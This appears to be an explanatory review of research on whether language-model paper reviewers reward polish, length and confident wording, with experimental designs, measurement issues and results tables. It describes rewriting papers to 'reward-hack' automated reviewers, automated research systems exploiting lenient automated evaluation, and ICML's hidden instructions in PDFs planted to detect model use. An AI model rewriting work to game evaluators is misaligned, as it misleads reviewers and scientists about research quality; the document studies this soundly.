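# Sensitivity of language-model paper reviewers to polish, length and confident tone

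## What does an automated paper reviewer do, and what counts as presentation?

In peer review, researchers judge each other's work before a journal or conference publishes it. A few researchers in the field read each submitted paper, and each of them scores it and writes a report on its strengths and weaknesses. In machine learning, where conferences carry as much prestige as journals, a senior researcher called an area chair then weighs the reports and recommends acceptance or rejection. These decisions are inconsistent. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments at NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, in which roughly half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from different reviewers. Reviewers are also in short supply. ICML, another large conference, received 6,538 submissions in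 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

An automated reviewer is a language model, or a system built on one, that reads a paper and returns a written review with scores. It appeals mainly because it is cheap and fast. The worry is that its scores may depend on the writing as well as the research. A language model can rewrite a paper to suit such a reviewer, and Baumann and colleagues put the cost of one rewrite at about 25 cents.

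### One review from start to finish

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical automated reviewer. It is part of The AI Scientist, a system that takes a machine learning project from idea to finished manuscript. The reviewer program puts the content of the manuscript's PDF into a prompt for OpenAI's o4-mini. The prompt tells the model to act as a researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue and includes the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines as a scoring rubric. The model returns a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions, limitations and ethical concerns, followed by scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, a confidence level, and an overall rating from 1 to 10. The program collects five such reviews, then another model call, acting as area chair, merges them into one and decides whether to accept or reject the paper.

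The meaning of a score depends on the rubric. On the review form in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), a soundness score of 1 means that the evidence contradicts or fails to support the main claims, or that the work has technical flaws. A soundness score of 4 means that the work is rigorous and thoroughly validated. A presentation score of 1 means that the paper is hard to understand, badly organised or missing essential details. For the overall rating, Baumann and colleagues use the scale of ICLR, a third large conference, where 4 is just below the acceptance threshold, 6 is just above it, and 8 is a good paper.

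They also ran their own manuscript through their reviewer, with GPT-5.1 as the model, and printed the review. It praises the timely framing, the large dataset and the very clear writing. The first two weaknesses it lists are that the main simulations use only two models and one prompt, and that similarity between texts is a poor measure of diversity of opinion. Both are fair points, and both appear in the paper's limitations section, as the review acknowledges.

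That is less odd than it sounds, because the manuscript is all that a reviewer of this kind has to go on. It does not rerun the experiments or open the code. If authors describe a real result and an invented one in the same way, the two look alike. (Human reviewers are often in much the same position.)

Yamada and colleagues compared their reviewer's decisions with ICLR's, using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. The reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. Two human committees judging the same NeurIPS papers in 2021 also reached 66%. The automated reviewer erred mostly by accepting papers that ICLR had rejected, while the human committees erred mostly by rejecting papers that the other committee had accepted.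 The automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers ICLR rejected in 2025, and the corresponding human figure was 17%. The comparison is rough because the papers came from different conferences, but a reviewer that accepts half of the rejected papers is lenient.

### Where automated reviewers are in use

Lu and colleagues built the first version of this reviewer for *The AI Scientist* (2024), a system that writes papers in bulk and so needs an automatic way to judge them. The reviewer used GPT-4o, with an acceptance threshold of 6. By 2026, researchers were also using its scores as experimental results. When Yamada and colleagues report that newer models and more computation produce better papers, they mean papers that the Automated Reviewer scores higher.

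Later systems use automated review at other points. CycleResearcher joins automated research and automated review in a loop. According to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), its papers scored 5.36 on the ICLR scale, compared with 5.69 for accepted papers. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ran in public until it had produced 166 papers. It reviews research proposals before any experiments are run. One agent accepts, rejects or sends back each proposal, and after repeated failures the system goes ahead with the best draft it has. Human volunteers recruited by Tang and colleagues wrote 282 reviews of the finished papers. In any of these designs, a system can optimize for the score that decides which work goes forward. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a "quality–score gap" that lets automated production exploit automated evaluation.

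Conferences have been more careful. The largest trial was at AAAI's 2026 meeting, where all 22,977 papers that reached full review received one labelled machine review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is more elaborate than The AI Scientist's. It makes separate passes over story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, using a Python interpreter to check mathematics and web search to find related work. It then criticises and revises its own draft. The whole run took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The reviews carried no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. Only 13.8% of the committee members who answered a survey said that the machine review had changed their view of the paper.

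Most other rules of 2026 concern human reviewers who want a model's help, and they vary a good deal:

- CVPR and ECCV, two computer vision conferences, prohibit it, as Kim and colleagues found in their survey of policies.
- ICML ran two policies side by side, one a complete ban. Under the other, reviewers could use a model to understand a paper and polish their text, but ICML's *LLM Policy* forbade them to ask it about strengths and weaknesses or to have it write the review.
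- ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use. A reviewer who uses a model must also hand in an original, self-written assessment under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*.
- NeurIPS bars reviewers from sharing submissions with unsanctioned models. It also set up an opt-in NeurIPS experiment that randomly assigns reviewers to work unaided, with open-ended help from a model, or with structured help.

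Separately from peer review, ICML also offered authors feedback from a Google tool on about 4,500 papers before the 2026 deadline.

Reviewers use models more than these rules allow. ICML hid instructions in the PDFs it sent to reviewers under the ban, so that a model given the file would put two telltale phrases into its output. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reports that this caught 795 reviews and led ICML to reject 497 of the offending reviewers' own submissions. The true number of reviews that involved a model was surely higher, since 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered Kim and colleagues' anonymous survey admitted to using one. Baumann and colleagues report that a text detector labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully machine-generated. Presumably models also chose some of the ratings in those reviews.

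Limited help from a language model does not seem to change scores on average. Kim and colleagues compared ICML papers randomly assigned to either a ban on language models or a permissive policy, and the mean scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. But this is evidence about the policies, which many reviewers broke, and it is of little use for predicting what happens when the model itself chooses the score.

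### Content and presentation

The content of a paper is what its authors did and found: the question, the method, the data, the results, and the claims that rest on them. Presentation is everything about the writing, framing and layout that could change while all of that stays the same. Take a clumsy sentence from an imaginary paper: "Our method have 71.2% accuracy in test set and baseline 69.8%, mean of three runs." Here it is with more polish, then with more length, then with a more confident tone:

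- "Averaged over three runs, our method reaches 71.2% accuracy on the test set, against 69.8% for the baseline."
- "We ran our method and the baseline three times each on the test set and averaged the results. Our method reached an average accuracy of 71.2%. The baseline reached an average accuracy of 69.8%, which is 1.4 percentage points lower."
- "Our method clearly outperforms the baseline, with a test accuracy of 71.2% against 69.8%, averaged over three runs."

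Polish is fluent, correct and well-organised wording. Length means using more words for the same information. Confident tone depends on how firmly the authors commit to their claims. Boosters such as "clearly" strengthen that commitment, and hedges such as "may" or "suggests" weaken it.

Tone is harder to separate from content. Whether a gap of 1.4 points over three runs is clear depends on how much the runs vary, and none of the sentences gives that. A strict reader could object that the booster adds a claim to the paper, so the last version differs in content. Experimenters who vary tone have to guard against this, and some do it better than others.

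Missing information causes a similar difficulty. On ICML's review form, which Kim and colleagues reproduce, "presentation" also covers how well a paper explains its relation to earlier work, and a note says that a superbly written paper gives an expert enough information to reproduce the results. If a revision adds a training setting that was left out, the research is the same, but the reviewer has more evidence about it, so a higher soundness score may be reasonable. A clean experiment therefore has to keep both the research and the reported information fixed.

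### What a good reviewer's scores should do

Write *s(c, p)* for the score that a reviewer gives to content *c* in presentation *p*. Two tests follow.

1. Scores for scientific merit should stay put when only presentation changes: *s(c, p′) − s(c, p)* should be about zero on average.
2. They should fall when the research gets worse: if *c⁻* is the same research with a serious flaw, *s(c⁻, p)* should be lower than *s(c, p)*.

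A reviewer needs both to ignore presentation and to detect flaws in the work. One that gives every paper a 6 is unaffected by presentation but can't distinguish good papers from bad ones. One that lowers its score after any edit will catch every flaw an edit introduces, but will also mark a paper down for a corrected typo. A model can also score the same paper differently on two readings. This is one reason to combine several reviews, which according to *The AI Scientist* can reduce the variance but did not make the reviewer more accurate.

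The test about presentation does not apply to every score on the review form. Rewriting a muddled paper clearly should raise its clarity or presentation score, which is meant to reflect the writing, but not its soundness score, because the evidence is the same. If the original prose was so bad that a reviewer could not find the evidence, a rewrite can fairly raise both.

ICML's rules let presentation affect a paper's overall rating at the bottom of the scale. One ground for a 2 out of 6 on its review form is writing so poor that the key claims are impossible to understand. People disagree about how much further presentation should affect the rating, for human reviewers as well as automated ones.

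### Score compression

Automated reviewers tend to give nearly the same score to papers of very different quality, which is called score compression. It is easy to confuse with inflation, which raises all scores together. Baumann and colleagues found substantial inflation even though they prompted the models to keep "incredibly high standards". GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 6.1, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. A conference could compensate for inflation by raising its acceptance threshold, but compression does more damage because it obscures the differences between papers.

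In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) grouped papers by one human reviewer's rating and excluded that reviewer from the rest of the comparison. Fully machine-generated reviews gave substantially higher scores than humans in every group, and their scores for soundness, contribution and presentation barely rose from the weakest papers to the strongest. *PRISM* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the text of reviews. Human reviewers identified more critical flaws in papers that were later rejected than in accepted ones, while five automated systems showed almost no difference on any measure. Some of the difference in the human reviews is expected, because those reviews helped determine the decisions.

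The compression is partial. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three models all rated accepted papers above rejected ones, but none reproduced the smaller gap in human ratings between papers accepted as posters and those chosen for talks.

A reviewer model's instructions also affect how much its scores vary. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) found that Qwen3-30B-A3B's scores were severely bunched without reviewer guidelines, and that the official NeurIPS guidelines reduced the bunching. Other instructions can cause bunching. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found low variance in the scores of AgentReview, a reviewing system whose prompt discourages any score of 7 or higher before the authors have replied.

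How widely a reviewer's ratings are spread affects how to read a change in score. Suppose a rewrite adds half a point to every paper, the acceptance threshold is 6, and ratings follow a bell curve around 5.5. If ratings are well spread, with a standard deviation of 2, the rewrite raises the share of papers above the threshold from 40% to 50%. If they are compressed, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same half point raises the share from 16% to 50%. A small shift on a ten-point scale can therefore change the outcome for many papers. Compression can also hide an effect, because a reviewer that gives the best and worst papers similar scores may also change its score little after a rewrite. That small change is then poor evidence that the reviewer is judging the content rather than the prose.

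## How can presentation be varied while the research stays the same?

Comparing the scores of polished and unpolished papers gives only weak evidence of whether automated reviewers reward polish, because better research is often better written. A group with time to rerun its experiments usually also has time to redraft its introduction, and authors with strong evidence have good reason to sound confident. If the polished papers score higher, the reviewer may be rewarding either the prose or the research. Adjusting for human ratings only partly solves this problem, since the human reviewers read the same prose and it may have influenced their ratings too.

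Experimenters therefore take a single paper, change how it is written, and see whether the score moves.

### The paired design

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, used this design to study confident tone. It has five steps.

1. Take a paper. They drew 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted and half rejected, spread evenly over 21 research areas. They removed author names, figures and appendices.
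2. Produce two versions. A language model, the rewriter (here Claude Opus 5), rewrites the original twice. One version gets more boosters and fewer hedges, and the other gets the reverse. The same rules apply to both: keep every result, number, citation and technical term, add and drop nothing, and stay at about the same length.
3. Check that the tone changed and that the content did not.
4. Have the automated reviewer score each version separately, with the same prompt, so that it never compares them side by side.
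5. Subtract one score from the other. This is a paired comparison: whatever makes one paper better than another is in both versions and cancels out.

The tone changed, but unevenly. The originals had 1.5 hedges per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6, so the confident versions are much closer to the originals than the cautious ones are.

### Did the content survive?

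The easiest way to check that a rewrite has kept the original's content is embedding similarity. An embedding model turns a passage into a long list of numbers, and the cosine between two lists is close to 1 when the passages resemble each other. Macharla Vasu and colleagues matched passages of each rewrite with their closest counterparts in the original, and the average cosines were between 0.997 and 0.999. A second measure, which compares the words and word pairs in the two texts and gives rare ones more weight, never fell below 0.992.

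These figures can hide changes in meaning. If 99 of 100 passages were unchanged and the last scored 0.8, the average would still be 0.998. Embeddings also poorly capture how strongly a sentence commits to its claim. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used a standard embedding model to compare "Global warming is real" with other sentences. Its similarity was 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 to "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

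Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a deployed program that uses embedding similarity to catch rewrites that change an instruction's meaning. The program missed all 56 altered instructions, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and had a similarity score of 0.96. It did worst on altered quantities and on "must" weakened to "should", which are changes that an experiment on tone has to rule out. The test sets were small, and some embedding models did better, including one from the family that Macharla Vasu and colleagues used, but a cosine similarity near 1 still mostly shows that a rewrite kept the original's words.

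Factual-consistency scores are meant to measure more directly whether the content stayed the same. AlignScore, the one used here, comes from a model trained to judge whether one text supports the statements in another. The cautious versions scored 0.895 and the confident ones 0.965. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues deleted the hedges and boosters before scoring, the cautious figure rose to 0.935, so the hedges account for much of the gap. These scores don't show whether AlignScore is oversensitive to wording or is correctly detecting that "X may cause Y" claims less than "X causes Y".

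False alarms are common. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) made seven kinds of meaning-preserving edit to summaries, and the scores from all six tools they tried, including AlignScore, changed to some degree. The tools were also less reliable on dense claims that overlap with much of the source document, and a paper's abstract consists largely of such claims.

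A stricter approach is to lock parts of the paper. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, the rewriter edits the manuscript's LaTeX source, the code that produces the typeset paper. A program then compares citations, cross-references, equations, code and bibliography files with the original. It sends violations back for repair, and the experimenters discard any version that still fails. The rewriter can still change the sentences that explain what a table shows, and in that experiment it could also change captions and table layout.

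Human readers do find changes that the programs miss. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) barred their rewriter from touching tables, figures, equations or numerical results. Three people then compared 30 pairs of versions without knowing which was the original, and rated how well each aspect had survived, from 0 (materially different) to 2 (preserved). The experimental setup averaged 1.93, but the main claims averaged 0.97, which means that readers typically found them partly different. Only 20 of the 30 pairs reached the study's 80% threshold for counting as preserved. Yang and colleagues conclude that the scientific content is unchanged, since the low ratings fall on framing. That is too generous, because a paper's main claims are part of its content. The rewrites had gone through several rounds of revision aimed at a higher review score, so lighter rewriting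 would probably preserve the claims better.

Gentler rewriters can also change a paper's content. For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), two raters compared 80 machine rewrites of abstracts with the 40 originals, and their notes mention added interpretation and dropped details. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found that most of the ten models they tested stated results more broadly than the source did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The risk is presumably smaller for full-length rewrites, which don't have to leave things out as summaries do. People can check the rewrites, but comparing two full papers line by line takes so long that experimenters check only a small sample.

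### Three ways to measure the difference

The simplest measure of the effect is the mean paired difference, in rating points. If paper *i* scores *aᵢ* in one version and *bᵢ* in the other, the mean paired difference is the average of *aᵢ − bᵢ* over all papers.

The preference ratio instead compares how many papers score higher in each version. Suppose that out of 100 papers, 40 score higher in the confident version, 10 score higher in the cautious one and 50 tie. The ratio is 40 to 10, or 4. A sign test estimates how easily chance could produce such a split by treating the 50 papers that didn't tie as coin tosses. In 50 tosses, a fair coin gives a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about once in 40,000 tries. Because the ratio leaves out ties, it can make an effect look larger than it is. For example, 4 papers against 1, with 95 ties, also gives a ratio of 4.

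A decision flip occurs when one version of a paper scores above the acceptance threshold and the other below it. Of these measures, flips are the closest to what authors care about, but they depend heavily on how near a reviewer's scores are to the threshold. Macharla Vasu and colleagues set the threshold at 4.5. Gemma 3 gave the confident versions an average of 7.2 and the cautious ones 6.7, and only 0.2% of papers flipped because nearly all of these scores were far above the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6's averages were slightly closer together, at 4.6 and 4.2, but they fell on either side of the threshold, and 21.0% of papers passed only in the confident version. With a threshold of 7, papers would presumably have flipped often under Gemma 3 too.

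Noise also flips decisions, in both directions. When Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed papers in native-sounding and non-native-sounding English, it accepted 11.1% of them only in the native-sounding version and 10.9% only in the non-native-sounding version. Bias is measured by the difference between these two rates, which is 0.2 percentage points, and the 22% total of flipped decisions is almost no evidence of it.

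### How large a shift has to be

To measure how much scores vary between readings of the same paper, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each model review ten papers ten times. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the standard deviation was 0.49. A paired comparison subtracts one noisy score from another, so the noise in the difference is larger:

√(0.49² + 0.49²) ≈ 0.69

Averaging over many papers shrinks it again. With 504 papers, the standard error, which is the typical error of the average, is

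0.69 / √504 ≈ 0.03

An average shift of 0.4 is about 13 times that, so chance is not a plausible explanation. In any single paper, though, 0.4 is well below the noise of 0.69. If the noise follows a bell curve and confident wording adds exactly 0.4 to every paper, the confident version will still score lower in about 28% of pairs. Real ratings are whole numbers, so many of those pairs tie instead. An author who rewrites a paper once and gets a better review therefore learns very little about whether the rewrite helped. Reducing the noise for one paper to 0.2 would take about 12 reviews of each version.

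This calculation covers only the noise between repeated reviews. If wording matters more for some papers than for others, the true standard error is somewhat larger. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* accounts for this by bootstrapping. It draws 5,000 random samples from the papers, recalculates the average for each sample, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of those averages.

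### Rewriting can move scores by itself

Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite whole papers in one direction only, towards a better review, and AI scores rose by 0.45 on average. This shows that a rewrite can raise scores, but not which feature of the new text raised them. The model may have fixed grammar, reordered arguments or replaced the authors' style with its own.

Rewriting in opposite directions deals with most of this. Let *r* be the effect of having been through the rewriter at all, *a* the effect of added confidence and *b* the effect of added caution:

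- confident version = original + *r* + *a*
- cautious version = original + *r* + *b*

Comparing a confident rewrite with a cautious one cancels the effect of rewriting that they share. That effect can be large enough to mislead. In an experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the original papers an average score of 5.29, the confident versions 4.74 and the cautious versions 4.52. An experimenter who had made only the confident versions would have concluded that confidence lowers scores by about half a point, but the confident versions scored 0.22 higher than the cautious ones. It is unclear why both rewrites scored lower than the originals. One possible reason is that both prompts included an instruction to delete every reference to an appendix, which may have removed signs of further evidence.

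The shared effect can also be positive. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, rewrites that put a paper's contributions up front gained 0.19 points on average, and rewrites that folded them into the narrative gained 0.05.

The cancellation is exact only if *r* is the same in both directions, and it probably differs slightly. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that 80% of matched sentences in the confident versions were identical to the original, against 72% in the cautious ones, so the rewriter made more changes to the cautious versions. The difference *a − b* also can't show whether confidence helps or caution hurts, because that requires comparing each version with the original, and that comparison includes *r*.

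### Regression toward the mean

Noisy scores can also mislead experimenters who ask which papers gain most, because of regression toward the mean. A paper's score is partly what the reviewer would give it on average and partly luck. Papers with very low scores include more than their share of unlucky ones, so their average rises if the reviewer scores the same papers again without changes. The average of papers with very high scores falls for the same reason.

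Its size depends on how much of the variation between scores is luck. For roughly bell-shaped scores, the expected second score is

*m* + *k* × (first score − *m*)

where *m* is the reviewer's average and *k* is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between papers. Take an average of 5, real differences with a standard deviation of 1 and noise of 0.5. Then *k* is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and a paper that first scored 3 can expect 3.4 the second time. If the reviewer compresses its scores, so that real differences have a standard deviation of only 0.5, *k* falls to 0.5 and the same paper can expect a 4. It has gained a full point without a single edit.

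In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, rewrites that combined all the favourable framings raised scores by an average of 1.42 points for papers the AI reviewer had first rated between 1 and 3, and lowered them by 0.88 for papers it had first rated between 8 and 10. When the study grouped papers by human ratings instead, the average change was between +0.10 and +0.28 in every group, so the first result does not show that rewriting helps weak papers and hurts strong ones. The study lists two possible causes of that result: regression toward the mean and the limits of the scale, since a paper rated 10 cannot go up. Grouping papers by a score that is not also the baseline avoids this problem, as does comparing two rewrites with each other.

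### A change of tone can change the claim

Opposite rewrites do not address the other main threat, which is that the two versions differ in content. Macharla Vasu and colleagues print sample rewrites of their own paper, and some of them change more than tone. The original's requirement that "the rewrite should preserve the scientific content" becomes a statement of fact in the confident version, "the rewrite preserves the scientific content". Papers in different styles "also differ" in quality in the original but "invariably differ" in the confident version. The cautious version changes "we therefore evaluate" to "we therefore attempt to assess".

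A reviewer that rates the last of these lower may have read it correctly, since saying you attempted an evaluation is a weaker claim than saying you did one. Some of the gap between confident and cautious versions could therefore be a fair response to weaker claims, and the similarity scores are too coarse to show how much. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also made versions in which a program used word lists and simple rules to add or remove only hedges or only boosters, leaving the surrounding text alone. These smaller edits help because a reader can see exactly which words changed, although a "may" inserted by a program weakens a claim as much as one inserted by a language model.

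## Does confident wording raise scores, and does native-sounding English?

Heavy hedging lowers a paper's score from automated reviewers, while native-sounding English makes almost no difference. Extra confidence may raise the score a little with some models. Most of the evidence comes from Macharla Vasu and colleagues, who gave their rewritten papers to six reviewer models. Three were the default models in their makers' chat products (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), and the other three have weights anyone can download (Gemma 3, Qwen3 VL and GLM 4.7). The training data of all six ended before 2026, so none could have learned which papers ICLR accepted that year.

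### Confident versions against cautious ones

All six models gave the confident version the higher score more often than the cautious one. The last two columns show the decision flips in each direction.

| Reviewer | Confident higher | Cautious higher | Tie | Ratio | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 7.0 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
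| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 39% | 6.0 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% | 3.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% | 2.9 | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 2.7 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 1.3 | 15.1% | 10.1% |

Chance is unlikely to explain any of these rows. The weakest result, Gemini's, has a *p*-value of 0.01, and the other five *p*-values are below 0.001.

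The ratios don't reliably show the size of the effect. GPT-5.5 and GLM 4.7 have nearly the same ratio, but the average gap between the two versions was 0.14 points for GPT-5.5 and 0.78 for GLM 4.7. Gemini's ratio is low partly because its scores are noisy, and noise pulls the ratio towards 1 whatever the effect of the wording. Its scores for a single paper have a standard deviation of 1.24 between readings, the highest of the six models. In 85% of pairs, the two versions scored within one point of each other.

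Macharla Vasu and colleagues repeated the comparison separately for papers that ICLR had accepted and papers it had rejected. The confident version did better with every model in both groups. Only Gemini's result on rejected papers could easily be due to chance.

It also doesn't seem to come from the wording of the review prompt. The standard prompt includes an instruction to give no "unwarranted benefit of the doubt to vague or unconvincing sections", which a model could take as a reason to mark down hedged prose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also reviewed a quarter of the papers with two shorter prompts that leave this instruction out. The ratio was 9.0 with the standard prompt and 8.8 and 7.4 with the shorter ones.

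Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model with the highest ratio, also agreed most closely with human reviewers. Its ratings of the original papers were closer to the human average than a single human reviewer's ratings were. This is fairly easy to achieve, because individual people disagree a lot, and a reviewer whose ratings stay near the middle of the scale will do well on this measure. Agreement with people on the papers as submitted also doesn't show how a model would score the same papers with more hedges in them.

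### Native-sounding and non-native-sounding English

The second pair of rewrites varied language proficiency. Earlier research on academic writing finds that native speakers tend to use a wider vocabulary, more stock academic phrases and more varied sentence structures. The rewriter increased all three in the native-sounding version and reduced them in the other. For example, one sentence became "Systematically investigating such effects is no straightforward matter" in the first version and "To study such effects in a systematic way is difficult" in the second. Both are correct English, since the prompts forbade spelling mistakes and obvious grammatical errors.

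Overall ratings barely changed. The preference ratios ranged from 0.9 to 1.3, none of them significant, and average scores differed by at most about 0.1.

A null result like this could mean that proficiency doesn't affect the reviewers' scores, or that the reviewers couldn't tell the two versions apart. To find out which, Macharla Vasu and colleagues reran 126 papers with an added instruction to put substantial weight on linguistic style, without mentioning proficiency. The ratio in favour of native-sounding English rose to 6.8 for GPT-5.5, 4.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2.9 for Gemma 3 and 2.2 for Gemini. So these four models could tell the versions apart, and they rated the native-sounding one higher when instructed to give weight to style.

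The check failed for the other two models. Qwen3 VL's ratio rose only to 1.7, which is not significant, and GLM 4.7's stayed at 1.0. But under the ordinary prompt, both had scored native-sounding versions significantly higher for clarity, as had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they did detect the difference. Clarity is the score that better prose should raise, and the scores for soundness, significance and evidence hardly changed.

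GPT-5.5 may be a partial exception, with a small bias towards native-sounding English. It accepted 6.2% of papers only when they were in native-sounding English and 3.0% only when they were in non-native-sounding English, or about 31 papers against 15. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven roughly 3 times in 100. With six models tested, one such result is not very surprising, but GPT-5.5 also favoured native-sounding English in one of the combined tests below.

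For those combined tests, the rewriter changed both features at once in 126 papers. The most informative comparison was between native-sounding but cautious papers and non-native-sounding but confident ones. All six models scored the confident version higher more often, and the difference was significant for four. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 24% of papers and the cautious version higher for 4%. When one version was both confident and native-sounding and the other was neither, the first scored higher up to 9.1 times as often as the second, with Gemma 3 showing the largest ratio. Gemini showed no significant preference in any of the combined tests, but with a quarter of the papers and that much noise, the tests could easily have missed one.

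*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* also supports the null result. Making the vocabulary and syntax of whole papers more sophisticated or simpler changed ratings by an average of +0.02 and +0.01, respectively.

An observational study points the other way. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, compared ChatGPT's quality scores for 99,277 journal articles with expert scores from the UK's national research assessment. In many fields, complex language in the abstract was more strongly associated with ChatGPT's scores than with the experts'. But this is a correlation across different articles, and the research in those with complex abstracts may have features that ChatGPT scores more highly than the experts do. The experiments rule this out by holding the research fixed, so they are better evidence of whether the language itself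 changes the score.

The non-native-sounding versions do not represent the authors with the most to lose, who write English with difficulty and may submit papers with wrong articles, broken agreement and sentences that a reader has to puzzle out. A language model wrote these versions to imitate an experienced researcher who works in a second language, and they contain none of those problems. The finding that such papers score no lower therefore does not extend to papers with real errors.

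### A reward for confidence or a penalty for hedging?

Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that reviewers "systematically reward confident rhetoric independent of scientific content". The score gap between the confident and cautious versions isn't enough to establish this, and comparisons with the original papers only partly support it. The cautious versions scored significantly below the originals with all six models, but the confident versions scored significantly above the originals with only two, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3, by 0.07 and 0.12 points. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini, the confident versions scored significantly below the originals.

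These comparisons still include the effect of rewriting itself. The proficiency rewrites provide a rough baseline for how a rewritten paper scores, because the same model produced them under the same content rules, without instructions to make them more or less confident.

| Reviewer | Original | Native / non-native | Confident | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.6 / 3.6 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
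| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.5 / 4.5 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.7 / 4.7 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.2 / 7.2 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.0 / 8.0 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.2 / 6.1 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

For every model, the confident version scores about the same as the two proficiency versions, and only the cautious version scores lower. This is clearest for Gemini, which scores all four rewrites well below the original and the confident one no lower than the native-sounding one. On these figures, most of the headline effect comes from models marking down cautious wording.

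However, the cautious version changed the amount of hedging far more than the confident version did. In a paper of 8,000 words, the original would contain about 12 hedges, the confident version 6 and the cautious version 109. The confident version would also have about 10 more boosters than the original. The original prose was already confident, so the rewriter had few hedges to remove. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of adding a lot of confidence, though it provides a good deal about the effect of hedging every third or fourth sentence, which few authors do.

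For all 504 papers, three of the models also reviewed the versions in which a program had edited only the hedges or only the boosters.

- Removing the added boosters from confident versions made a significant difference only with Claude Sonnet 4.6, where 23% of papers scored lower and 14% higher.
- Adding hedges to confident versions, from 0.7 to 7.0 per thousand words, lowered scores with all three models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39% of papers scored lower and 6% higher.
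- Adding boosters to cautious versions, from 0.8 to 2.9 per thousand words, also lowered scores with all three.

The added boosters didn't help, as they should have if reviewers simply rewarded confidence. Perhaps a sentence that is both emphatic and tentative sounds confused, or perhaps the program put words where no writer would. Bad placement may also have affected the hedging results, because the same kind of program inserted the hedges. With GPT-5.5, inserting hedges lowered the scores of 23% of papers and raised those of 7%, while inserting boosters lowered the scores of 21% and raised those of 7%. Gemini's figures are similarly close. For these two models, clumsy insertion might explain much of the apparent penalty for hedges, although the program inserted about three times as many hedges as boosters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model for which hedges clearly did more damage than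 boosters. Testing a version with neutral words inserted by the same program would help settle this.

An independent experiment with older models also found a penalty for cautious wording. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, reworded the key claims of 100 ICLR 2025 papers to make cautious, neutral and bold versions, which Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 then scored from 0 to 10. Cautious wording lowered scores by 0.52 points with Gemini 2.5 and 0.26 with GPT-5.1. Neutral wording made no significant difference with either model, so rephrasing alone did not cause the drop.

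Bold wording lowered scores by 0.10 with Gemini 2.5 and by 0.24 with GPT-5.1. Wang and colleagues say the bold versions scored nearly the same as the originals. That is fair for Gemini 2.5 but not for GPT-5.1, where bold wording lowered scores about as much as cautious wording did.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five language models as judges of answers to questions and instructions, rather than of papers, and found that expressions of certainty and uncertainty affected all five. When judging how well an answer followed instructions, the models favoured neutral wording over wording that stressed certainty.

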